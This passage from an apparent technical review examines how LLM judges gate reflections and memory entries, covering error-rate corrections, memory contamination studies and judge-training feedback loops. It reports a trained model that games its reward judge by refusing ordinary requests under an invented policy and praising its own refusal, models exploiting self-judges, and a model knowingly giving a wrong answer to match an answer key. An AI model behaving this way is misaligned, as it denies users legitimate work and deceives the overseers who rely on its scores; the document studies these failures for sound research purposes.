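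A judge that wrongly accepts none of 100 labelled bad reflections could still have a false-accept rate of about 3%. Human labels also contain errors, since two annotators who reviewed the same 80 conversations found defects in 15 and 9 of them.

### Other ways to correct an average

If the team can label part of the current batch, it can use prediction-powered inference instead of the Rogan–Gladen formula. This method adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts to the judge's average. In the running example, the judge accepts 48% of reflections and people rate 30% as good, so the correction is −18 points and the estimate is 48 − 18 = 30%. A refined version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the labels poorly.

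Suppose the team labels 200 randomly chosen reflections and has the judge's verdicts on another 1,000. All the methods below give an estimate of 30% on average, but their margins of error differ.

| Method | 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ±5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±11 |

For this judge, the simple version does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, and the weighted version does only slightly better. The Rogan–Gladen formula has the widest margin of error because it divides by J, but it can reuse old labels on a new batch, whereas prediction-powered inference needs a new labelled sample each time. A more accurate judge would make both methods more precise.

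Continuous calibration uses the judge's numerical scores, which carry more information than accept-or-reject verdicts. The team uses labelled examples to fit a curve that converts each score into a probability of being good, then averages those probabilities over the batch. The team can also use this method to set thresholds. With a separate curve for each kind of work, it could accept any reflection with at least a 70% chance of being good, whatever its raw score.

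The calibration curve goes out of date when the share of good reflections changes, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. In the running example, 56% of accepted reflections are good when 30% of the batch is good, and 75% are when half the batch is. A curve fitted to the 30% batch would still assign accepted reflections in the 50% batch an average probability of about 56%. The Rogan–Gladen formula handles the change correctly.

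### Why a corrected average leaves single verdicts wrong

None of these methods identifies which reflections the judge got wrong. After the correction, the team knows that about 210 of the 480 accepted reflections are bad, but all 480 are still in the training set, and the 30 good reflections that the gate rejected are still missing from it.

Applied to each verdict, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an accepted reflection a value of (1 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 1.17 and a rejected one a value of (0 − 0.3) / 0.6 = −0.5. These values average to exactly 30% over the batch. But every accepted reflection gets the same 1.17, whether it correctly identifies the date filter as the cause or wrongly attributes the error to time zones. Using 1.17 as a training weight would change the size of the update but not its direction.

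The gate needs more information about each reflection to remove the bad ones. It could compare the reflection with the record of the attempt, retry the task, or send doubtful cases to a person. The labelled sample can help the team choose a new check, because the 44 or so bad reflections among the 100 accepted ones may share features that the check could detect.

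## Gating what is stored in memory

Saving a reflection to memory leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Before a later task, the software retrieves a few entries that look relevant and adds them to the prompt. When a false reflection is used in training, its effect blends with those of thousands of other texts. A stored one keeps its exact wording and has no effect until the software retrieves it, but then it may be the only advice the model has. A team can quickly delete a stored entry, whereas undoing one text's effect on trained parameters usually means retraining without it.

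One false entry in memory can cause errors on many tasks. In the running example, 44% of the accepted reflections are bad. If each task retrieved four of them at random, 90% of tasks would see at least one bad reflection. At the stricter threshold, where precision is 84%, about half would. Precision therefore matters more than Youden's J, as it does in filtered fine-tuning with plenty of candidates.

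Much of the evidence on memory gates concerns stored facts or records of attempts. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested gates on whole attempts, which three agents later retrieved as examples. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What enters the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial correct examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
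| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that an LLM judge approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents performed worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new. Using an LLM judge to decide what to store helped a great deal with health records, but in driving, the resulting memory worked less well than a fixed set of 180 correct examples. When a new task resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce a similar output, repeating any mistake in the stored one. The system could then store the new output too, so the mistake could spread to later tasks.

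According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), many systems that store reflections save lessons based on the agent's own judgement, with no separate gate that checks whether the lessons are true.

### Checking facts against their source

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a gate for facts that an agent extracts from conversations and documents, not for reflections. A language model rates how strongly the source supports each fact five times, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The gate stores the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7.

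The gate was tested on equal numbers of true and false facts, so a memory that stored everything would be 50% contaminated. Each false fact was a true one with one detail changed, so that "moved from Sweden" became "moved from Germany". Two of the tests used real conversations, with 50 pairs of facts in LoCoMo-Contam and 41 in MSC-Contam. MemContam used 1,000 pairs from synthetic texts. As a control, a second gate randomly accepted each fact with 60% probability. The false-accept rates and J below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

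| Test | Gate | True facts accepted | False facts accepted | J | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo-Contam | ConsistencyGate | 58% | 30% | 0.28 | 34.1% |
| | Random | 90% | 82% | 0.08 | 47.7% |
| MSC-Contam | ConsistencyGate | 93% | 54% | 0.39 | 36.7% |
| | Random | 83% | 80% | 0.02 | 49.3% |
| MemContam | ConsistencyGate | 100% | 1% | 0.99 | 1.2% |
| | Random | 60% | 58% | 0.02 | 49.3% |

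The synthetic result is close to perfect, but Zhang and Li treat it as an upper bound. The texts were short and clear, and the same model wrote and checked the false facts. On real conversations, the gate let through a third to a half of the false facts. The samples are also small. On LoCoMo-Contam, 15 of the 44 accepted facts were false, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 49%.

Even these tests may overstate how well the gate works. The researchers put the true facts into memory beforehand, and the gate consulted that memory when it judged each claim. In normal use, the correct version often wouldn't be there for comparison. The scores on later questions also can't show how much the gate helped, because the true facts were already in memory.

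The random control on real conversations accepted far more than 60% of the facts, perhaps because one remark can yield several candidate facts, each with its own chance of acceptance. This makes it a poor match for ConsistencyGate, which accepted only 44% of the facts on LoCoMo-Contam. The control still supports the main comparison, because random acceptance should leave contamination near 50% however many facts it accepts. On unaltered conversations, random filtering lowered the question-answering score from 0.271 to 0.227, while ConsistencyGate lowered it only to 0.267.

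The low recall on LoCoMo-Contam suggests a risk in gating reflections this way. The gate's prompt requires explicit support. Facts in MSC-Contam tend to appear in a single plain statement, such as a speaker's occupation, while those in LoCoMo-Contam are often implicit or spread over many turns. A record of an attempt rarely states why something failed, so a similar gate might reject many correct diagnoses.

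Zhang and Li varied the threshold only on the synthetic test. The table shows contamination with four different models as the judge.

| Threshold | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma4-31B | Llama4-Scout | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.9% | 3.4% | 14.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.4% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Most of Llama4-Scout's wrong acceptances had average scores between 0.5 and 0.7, so a small change in the threshold removed nearly all of them. The threshold made no difference with Llama-3.3-70B. The sweep can't show whether 0.7 is a good choice for real conversations, where a stricter gate might reject even more than 42% of the true facts.

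They also tried a threshold that rises as the memory fills:

threshold = 0.4 + 0.4 × (entries stored / capacity).

An acceptance threshold that rises as memory fills is most lenient at the start, when a false entry has the longest time to do damage. With a capacity of 500, the threshold is 0.48 at 100 entries and reaches 0.7 only at 375. On the synthetic test with Qwen2.5-32B, contamination was 5.9% under this rule and 1.2% with the threshold fixed at 0.7. The rule makes more sense as a way to save space than to keep out false entries, and Zhang and Li recommend it only when a team can't tune a fixed threshold.

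### Labelling attempts instead of discarding them

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores every lesson the model writes and uses a judge only to decide what kind of lesson to ask for. The judge labels each attempt at a task a success or a failure without seeing the right answer. The model is then told to describe strategies that worked if the label is success, or pitfalls and how to avoid them if it is failure.

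On the shopping tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the judge's labels were right 72.7% of the time. The researchers simulated judges with accuracies from 50% to 100% by flipping correct labels at random. The agent's success rate stayed similar between 70% and 90% accuracy and was highest with perfect labels.

An agent completed 39.0% of these tasks without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes only, and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The last gain is about six tasks, so it is suggestive at best. But adding failures to the memory of an older system, which stores routines from past attempts, lowered its completion rate from 44.4% to 42.2%.

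In ReasoningBank, a wrong label does limited damage because the model that writes the lesson still reads the attempt. If the judge labels a failed product search a success, the lesson may still correctly explain how the site's filters work. A gate that discards attempts loses everything in the ones it wrongly rejects. Suppose half the attempts succeed and the judge is right 72.7% of the time on both successes and failures. A gate that kept only attempts judged successful would lose 27% of the real successes, and 27% of what it kept would be failures. ReasoningBank would write 27% of its lessons under the wrong instructions, but it would still have a lesson from every attempt.

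This tolerance was shown with random simulated errors, and systematic errors could do more harm. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) found, using ReasoningBank's own instructions, that even a correct label can lead to a bad lesson.

Each of Nakayashiki's 256 invented tasks offered two tools for the same job. One had succeeded in 80–93% of past runs and the other in 50–70%. In the main test, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson about that failure. A fresh session of the same model then saw both success rates and chose a tool for the next run. Averaged over 11 models, the sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note instead.

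The lesson led models to choose the worse tool mainly when the prompt also included news that the previous run had failed. With the same lesson and news of a success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time. The effect was about four times as large when the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent, but in those tasks a recent failure could reasonably suggest a new fault, so choosing the other tool wasn't clearly a mistake. Six of the models accounted for most of the effect.

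Changing the instructions helped more than a gate on labels could have, because the labels were already right. Nakayashiki tried one set of instructions for both outcomes, which let the writer say that nothing needed to change. With those instructions, the model chose the worse tool 3.1% of the time.

### No feedback on rejected entries

When a gate discards an entry, it gets no feedback on whether the entry would have helped. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an "apple tasting" problem, named after a shopper who can find out whether an apple is good only by buying it. The paper's gate chooses which facts about a user to store. If the assistant later retrieves and uses a stored fact, that counts as positive feedback. If it doesn't, the fact may be useless or may not have been needed yet.

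Their method estimates how likely each fact is to be useful, starting from data on other users. It adds a bonus for uncertainty and stores the fact if the total reaches a threshold. The gate is therefore more lenient with kinds of fact it has rarely tried, and becomes stricter as feedback arrives.

The next table compares this method with storing everything and with two prompts for an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini. It shows how often a useful fact was still in memory when the assistant needed it. When the memory was full, each new fact replaced the oldest one.

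| Rule | Room for 60 facts | 120 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 17.4% | 35.9% | 56.9% | 80.6% |
| LLM judge, earlier prompt | 23.0% | 33.0% | 44.5% | 47.3% |
| LLM judge, detailed prompt | 23.9% | 36.0% | 53.7% | 68.1% |
| Ji and colleagues' method | 24.1% | 38.6% | 58.7% | 84.5% |

The judges helped when memory was very small, because each useless fact they rejected left room for another. With room for 500 facts, they did worse than no gate. Results for the judge with the earlier prompt hardly improved once there was room for more than 250 facts, presumably because it had already rejected many of the useful ones. The best threshold therefore depends on the size of the memory as well as on the judge.

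This feedback measures whether a lesson is used, not whether it is true. An agent might retrieve a false lesson about a common task every day and follow it every time. Accepting a false lesson can also keep the agent from discovering the error. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a software call always fails. The agent then stops making the call, so it never sees evidence that the call can work.

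Storing a random sample of rejected reflections would supply some of the missing feedback. In the running example, the gate rejects 520 reflections, of which 30 are good. Storing a random 10% of the rejected reflections would add about 52 to memory, including about three good ones. A sample this small could easily contain one good reflection or five, so it would give only a rough estimate of how many good reflections the gate rejects. The sample would also show which kinds of good reflection the judge tends to reject, and whether they fall just below the threshold.

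This lowers the memory's precision from 56% to about 51%. To limit the damage, the team could mark these entries as experimental and delete them after the test. It could also withhold each entry from a random half of the tasks that would retrieve it, then compare success with and without the entry to measure whether it helps, which a count of retrievals can't do.

### Accepting an entry on trial

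Because stored text is easy to remove, a system can also accept an entry first and judge it by what happens next. Costa (2025), in *Instruction-Level Weight Shaping*, describes an assistant for technical support that rewrites its own standing instructions in this way:

1. After a session, a model reflects on the conversation and proposes an edit.
2. The system puts the edit into use at once.
3. It compares users' ratings, from 1 to 5 stars, over equal numbers of sessions before and after the edit.
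4. It keeps the edit if the average has risen by at least 0.05 stars and a statistical test gives a p-value of 0.05 or less.
5. If the edit fails, the model gets one chance to repair it. After a second failure, the system restores the earlier instructions.

In one case the assistant blamed scheduled jobs for the memory use of a process that only serves web traffic. The operator corrected it, and the assistant turned the correction into a rule in its reflection. In a new session on the same problem, the assistant found the cause in its first reply.

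The statistical rule needs far more data than its 0.05-star margin suggests. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, a comparison of two sets of 50 sessions passes only if their averages differ by at least about 0.33 stars. Costa's system made an update about every four sessions (80 in about 300), so the test could detect only very large changes. Early on, Costa, the only operator, rolled back about a quarter of the proposed edits, so much of the gating probably depended on human judgement. The study did not test a version without the gate. In a before-and-after comparison, a run of easy support tickets can also look like an improvement. Assigning sessions at random to the old or new instructions would avoid this problem.

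In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) test each candidate lesson before it enters permanent memory. Their system temporarily gives the agent the lesson and compares its results with and without it on three sets of tasks: tasks the lesson should help with, tasks that look similar but mostly call for different behaviour, and tasks the agent can already do. By default, the gate requires an average gain of at least 3 percentage points on the first set, failures on at most 5% of the second, and an average loss of at most 1 point on the third.

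In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 lessons. Another 101 improved results enough on the first set but failed the other requirements or a later attempt to narrow their scope. These rejected lessons failed an average of 22.8% of the second set, compared with 1.3% for the accepted lessons. A gate that checked only for improvement, like the retry that *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* uses to gate its memory, could have accepted many of these overly broad lessons.

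Tang and colleagues also replaced the tests with an LLM judge, in one of the few direct comparisons of gates on lessons themselves. With the judge, the agent's success rate fell from 39.8% to 36.7% on WebArena, and its score fell from 78.8% to 74.1% on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps. On all five benchmarks compared, the judge did slightly worse than a gate with any one of the three sets of tests removed. But the tests take a lot of computation, since the default sets contain 40 tasks in total and each candidate lesson can require 80 attempts.

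A system can also keep judging entries after it has accepted them. Xiong and colleagues deleted a record if the agent had retrieved it several times and the tasks that used it scored poorly on average. Deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the scores were based on correct answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when they came from an LLM judge. Deletion can therefore correct a gate's mistakes only if the later scores are reliable, and a weak judge may delete good records.

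### Choosing when to use a stored reflection

A system need not show the model a stored reflection every time. In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent up to six attempts at each of 134 ALFWorld household tasks. The agent wrote reflections after its failures, and no judge filtered them. It eventually completed 74.6% of the tasks without any reflections, 76.1% when it saw its reflections before every new attempt, and 81.3% when the system withheld them at random 25% of the time.

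The 25% schedule did best of the five tested, but it beat constant use by only seven tasks, so it isn't a reliable setting for other systems. With constant use, the agent solved 15 tasks that it missed without reflections, but missed 13 that it solved without them, which helps explain why using reflections only some of the time could work. A mistaken reflection can keep the agent repeating the same wrong approach, while a fresh attempt may happen on a different one.

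The value of reflections also varied between models. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GPT-5.4 nano's success rate after six attempts was 55% with Reflexion's method and 39% when it simply tried again. GLM-4.7-FlashX's was 46% with the method and 50% without it.

A system can also use a judge to decide which entries suit the current task. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested this on stored facts and preferences about users. In both versions of its method, a model describes how each retrieved memory relates to the question, and fixed rules then decide whether the memory enters the prompt. Compared with showing every retrieved memory word for word, the two versions reduced failures by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points across four kinds of task. But on the tasks where the assistant should have used a preference, it failed to do so 7.6 and 5.3 points more often. A wrong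 rejection at this stage affects only the current answer, because the entry stays in memory for later questions.

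## What happens over repeated rounds of judging and training

Training on accepted reflections changes the reflections a model writes next, which the judge then assesses. Over several rounds, the effect of a slight preference in the judge can build up, and the judge's error rates can change. The experiments in this section used answers or instructions instead of reflections, but the loop is similar.

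### Forecasting how far a value will move

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to hold a particular value, then followed that value over repeated rounds. Some of the models favoured risky gambles, and others tended to write insecure code. Each round had four steps:

1. The model wrote six candidate answers to each prompt.
2. A judge compared each candidate with an alternative answer and kept the two candidates it preferred.
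3. The model trained on the kept answers.
4. The researcher measured the value again on separate prompts.

The value ran from 0 to 1. For gambling, it was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, the model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and the value was a score for how insecure its answers were.

Multiplying two measurements from each round, spread and agreement, gives a forecast of the selection differential, which is the average value score of the kept answers minus the average of all six candidates. Spread is the standard deviation of the value scores among the six candidates for a prompt, averaged over prompts. Agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the candidates' value scores. Over 367 rounds, the forecast accounted for about 80% of the variation in the actual selection differentials (R² = 0.80).

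The product can leave out the selection intensity because it happens to be close to 1. Keeping the best two of six normally distributed scores gives an intensity of about 0.95. Keeping only the best one would give 1.27 and keeping the best three would give 0.70, so a team with a different rule would have to include this factor.

The researcher predicted the effect of training by assuming that the model's next value would equal the average of the kept answers. Across 340 rounds, this method's predictions for the next round were off by 0.081 on average, a modest improvement over the 0.128 error from assuming no change. The improvement was much larger over a whole run. Using only measurements from the first round, the method predicted the final value with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for assuming no change.

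Most of the change happened in the first round. The average change was 0.31 after one round and 0.43 after four, so a team that first checked after round four would be checking three rounds after most of the change had happened.

The movement slows because selection depends on variety among the answers, and each round reduces it. Suppose the model picks the risky gamble in half of its answers to every prompt, which makes the spread 0.5, and the judge's agreement is 0.3. The gamble then appears in 65% of the kept answers. If agreement stays at 0.3, the next three rounds raise the share to 79%, 91% and almost 100%. By then the answers are nearly all the same, so the judge has almost nothing to choose between.

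The researcher also tried changing each quantity during a run. In one run, the answers had become so similar that the value stopped changing. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the value started changing again. In another, a model had become strongly risk-seeking, and the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answer. This set agreement to −1 and reversed the trend. Each intervention was tried only once.

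The error came mainly from changes in agreement as the model's answers changed. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the value rose in some and fell in others, which could not be predicted from the first round's agreement. The experiment also covered only two small model families and short runs.

A team could make the same measurements on reflections before training. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at 0.2 with how accurately a reflection diagnoses an error and at 0.5 with how confident it sounds. If the gate keeps the best two of six, the accepted reflections will be about 0.19 standard deviations more accurate than the batch average and sound about 0.48 more confident. Training on them would then change the model's tone considerably faster than its accuracy.

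### Why a rising acceptance rate is ambiguous

Filtered fine-tuning trains a model to produce reflections that the judge accepts, so a rising acceptance rate mainly shows that training is working as designed. The reflections may be getting better, or the model may be learning to produce whatever this particular judge scores highly.

In the running example, the judge accepts 90% of good reflections and 30% of bad ones. If those rates never changed, repeated full rounds with new reflections would have these results:

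| Completed rounds | Good reflections | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 48% |
| 1 | 56% | 64% |
| 2 | 79% | 78% |
| 3 | 92% | 85% |

The acceptance rate could not exceed 90%, because the judge accepts only 90% of good reflections. If it reaches 95%, the judge's error rates must have changed. Good reflections may have become easier to recognise, or bad ones may have become more convincing.

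Below that ceiling, a rising acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the model has improved, because the rate also rises when bad reflections become more persuasive. People can distinguish the two cases by labelling about 50 accepted reflections as good or bad. Suppose the rate has risen from 48% to 66%. About 82% of the labelled reflections should be good if the model has improved, and about 41% if its bad reflections have only become more persuasive.

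A change in the tasks can also affect the rate, as it did in Minder and colleagues' trial. To compare rounds fairly, a team needs to generate reflections on the same prompts in every round.

As the acceptance rate rises, a fixed threshold selects less strongly. Raising the threshold makes selection stronger again, but by then the reflections already score well with the judge, and the remaining differences in score may have little to do with quality.

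### Training that fools a second judge

A separate judge can sometimes reveal that a model is exploiting the judge used in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b as a gold standard and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, from 0 to 9, for answers to a wide range of instructions. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first.

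The researchers then trained three small language models with GRPO, using one of the small judges as the only reward source. The gold-standard judge scored the trained models on 1,000 new prompts. The table shows how well several small judges agreed with the gold-standard judge before training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Gold-standard score by the end of training |
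|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B without reasoning | 0.88 | collapsed |
| The same, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.90 | collapsed |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, not taught by the gold standard | 0.86 | collapsed |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning, taught by the gold standard | 0.86 | high |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, taught by the gold standard | 0.89 | high |

The judges' agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers did not predict training results. Two judges with an agreement of 0.86 led to opposite results. Most models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the highest possible score from their own judge, while the gold-standard judge rated them worse and worse. Larger judges only delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

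The high scores in the last two rows were misleading too. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of a trained Llama-3.1-8B, they found it had learned to refuse requests. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it cited a policy against writing essays. It then added a marker that appeared to end the response, a note praising the refusal, and the text of an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had requested. The model followed this pattern consistently in the outputs they inspected.

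The gold-standard judge kept rewarding these outputs even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On the creative-writing section of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, the trained Llama scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, but another Llama, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them, nearly matching OpenAI's o3.

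Scores from the gold-standard judge rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps, then much faster once the models had apparently found an effective strategy, so a short trial might have missed the problem.

Self-praise could be particularly hard to guard against in reflections. A judge can be told to ignore self-praise in an answer. But a reflection is the model's account of its own work, so the judge can't ignore the claims about that work and needs to check them against the record of the attempt.

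### A model judged by a frozen copy of itself

Training with a self-judge can still work when the judge has something definite to check. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, using verdicts from a frozen copy of the original model. The judge didn't see the correct answer. It saw only the model's final answer, so the model couldn't influence it with extra commentary.

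The researchers tried four prompts for the judge on Countdown's arithmetic puzzles. With all four, the judge initially rejected most wrong answers. As training continued, the model learned to exploit the three less explicit prompts, and the judge began accepting many wrong answers. With the most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20%, much as it did with an exact checker.

The judge also made mistakes on simple integration problems, accepting about 10% of incorrect solutions and rejecting about 10% of correct ones. The model still improved, although the false-accept rate gradually rose. Some of those apparent false accepts were probably correct solutions in a format the exact checker couldn't read.

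In the full version of the loop, the model also generated its own practice problems. It reached 43% on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, an improvement of 8% over the base model, and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues think the frozen judge probably limited further improvement. In a separate test, a model that started at 50% reached 67% with GPT-4o as its judge, even though GPT-4o scored only 42% on the same problems.

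A judge can be worse at solving problems than the model it judges and still be useful if checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with integrals. Checking a reflection isn't always easier than writing it, especially if the judge can't see the record of the attempt.

Late-2026 reports suggest that some models also consider how training will use their outputs. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found such reasoning in evaluations that never mentioned training. In *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them*, N8 Programs (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5.2 knowingly giving a wrong answer because it expected the answer key to reward that answer.

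### How noisy scores overstate progress

Even if no model exploits the judge, selecting the highest scores makes progress look larger than it is, an effect known as the winner's curse. Each score combines real quality with random error, and the highest score in a group is usually inflated partly because its error happened to be positive.

Hu and Tang (2026) studied the winner's curse in models that rewrite their own instructions (*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*). In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the system scored them on a small set of test questions. The system kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instructions, then reused the same questions in the next round. The researchers measured real accuracy on 600 other questions.

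Their formula gives the average size of the error. Let s be the standard deviation of the rewrites' true effects and e the standard deviation of the independent error in each measurement. On average, the rewrite with the largest measured effect out of four appears to beat the mean by 1.03 × √(s² + e²), but only a fraction s² / (s² + e²) of that lead is real.

Suppose s is 3 percentage points and, with 16 questions, e is 6 points. The winner appears to lead by 6.9 points, but only 1.4 of those are real. With 256 questions, e falls to 1.5 points. The apparent lead shrinks to 3.5 points, but the winner is better, with a real lead of 2.8 points.

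In the main experiment, the final score on the selection questions exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On one task, a loop with 16 questions showed a gain of 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6. After the first round, most proposed rewrites were harmful.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not solve the problem. Under one rule, the rewrite that scored best on half of the questions was kept only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs with 16 questions, this rule finished 1.6 points below simply keeping the best rewrite, though the difference could be due to chance. Using a strict statistical test lost most of the possible gain on a question-classification task, with final scores 7.4 points lower for one model and 12.3 points lower for another.

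Hu and Tang found that a better remedy was to score the starting and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's nominal budget. It removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of that size can still hide a small improvement, so reliably measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

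The study selected instructions, but the average score of accepted reflections is inflated for the same reason. If half of the variation in a judge's scores is random noise, scoring the accepted reflections again with new calls to the judge will remove about half of their lead over the batch average. The remaining half may still come from the judge's consistent preference for polish, which only an outside check can reveal.

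### When selection backfires

Each loop described so far trains a single model. When two models train on each other's outputs, selecting better texts for one of them can make either model worse.

*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. Earlier theoretical work found that a single model trained on outputs people selected moves steadily towards their preferences. In the new analysis, two models each train on a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and selected outputs, and some of those outputs come from the other model.

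Selecting for accuracy can leave a model less accurate after repeated rounds. As a simplified example, suppose selection makes model A's reflections one unit more accurate but one unit less detailed. Model B trains on these reflections and loses 1.5 units of accuracy because they lack detail. Model A then trains on model B's reflections and loses the same 1.5 units, so it ends up half a unit less accurate than it would have been without selection.

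Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with a captioning model and an image generator, but under their update rule, repeated training would move the two models away from the point where the calculation applies. A simulation that does reach a stable state is better evidence. In it, when the two models strongly influenced each other, increasing the share of selected data for one model improved that model and harmed the other.

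The analysis also shows that if real data makes up a large enough share of both models' training sets, the models settle at a single stable point. Under the same conditions, the difference in alignment between the models at that point and models trained only on real data is at most proportional to the share of generated data. This limits both how much the loop can harm the models and how much it can improve them.

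This could matter for agents that share a memory of lessons or train on each other's reflections. It could also matter when a team regularly retrains the judge on reflections from the model it judges, because the judge and the model then form a loop of this kind. The proofs show that selection can backfire, but they make strong assumptions about how the models learn, so they don't establish how often it does.

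### What the remedies cost

Freezing the judge makes scores comparable between rounds. If the same judge with the same prompt accepts more reflections on the same tasks, the reflections must have changed. But the judge's error rates can still change, since they depend on what the model writes. If the model finds a new way to get bad reflections accepted, a frozen judge will keep accepting them. It may also eventually limit how much the model can improve. If a team replaces the judge, both the old and new judges should first score the same batch so that the team can reset the threshold.

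One proposal for reinforcement learning is to have the original model, saved before training, review each attempt and decide whether training can use it. If the original model has good values, it could reject updates that would erode them. For example, if a delivery robot found that it could save time by driving over pedestrians, the original model could reject that attempt before training made the behaviour more likely. Copies saved later in training would also judge the attempts, and any disagreement between copies would prompt an investigation.

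The original model may, however, lack concepts that the later one has learned. It might approve of driving over a box because it can't infer that someone is inside. The proposal suggests teaching it those concepts by training it to predict events in the environment, but that would change the judge, so the team would have to check its verdicts again. A language model could also learn to win the original model's approval by writing persuasively. When judging reflections, the original model would share many of the writer's mistakes, since the two are identical at the start of training. The proposal includes no experiment, and having the original model judge every attempt would add considerably to the compute needed for training.

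New data from outside the loop can restore variety and limit drift. People could write some of the reflections, or a different model could write them from the same records. If half of the training texts come from outside and skip the gate, the judge selects only half of the texts used in each update. The outside texts also contain their writers' habits and errors. If they pass through the same gate, the judge has more variety to select from, which speeds up movement in the wrong direction if it scores the wrong trait highly.

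A second judge that never affects training takes relatively little compute, because it can score a small sample from each round. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, it would have exposed the problem with the judges that didn't reason, but not with the reasoning judges that had learned from the second judge. Its scores would also stop being an independent measure of progress if a team used it to choose thresholds or decide which version of the model to keep, because those choices would favour whatever it happened to overrate. People should still read some of the accepted texts, because the researchers discovered the false refusals that way.

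Accepting a fixed fraction of the reflections keeps the selection pressure constant. If the gate always keeps the best two of six, the selection intensity stays at about 0.95, while selection by a fixed threshold may weaken as the model learns to pass it. But the gate keeps selecting even when the remaining differences between reflections are trivial or due to noise. The team also can't use the acceptance rate as a warning, because it is fixed, so they would need to track something else, such as the lowest score that passed.

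Accepting a fixed fraction of reflections limits how quickly an exploit can spread. When the gate keeps a third of the reflections, any one kind can at most triple its share in each round. If the model then generates reflections in the same proportions as the accepted ones, an exploit that starts in one reflection in a million needs at least 12 rounds to reach half of them. If the gate keeps only a tenth, the exploit can reach half in six rounds, so the team has half as many rounds in which to notice it.
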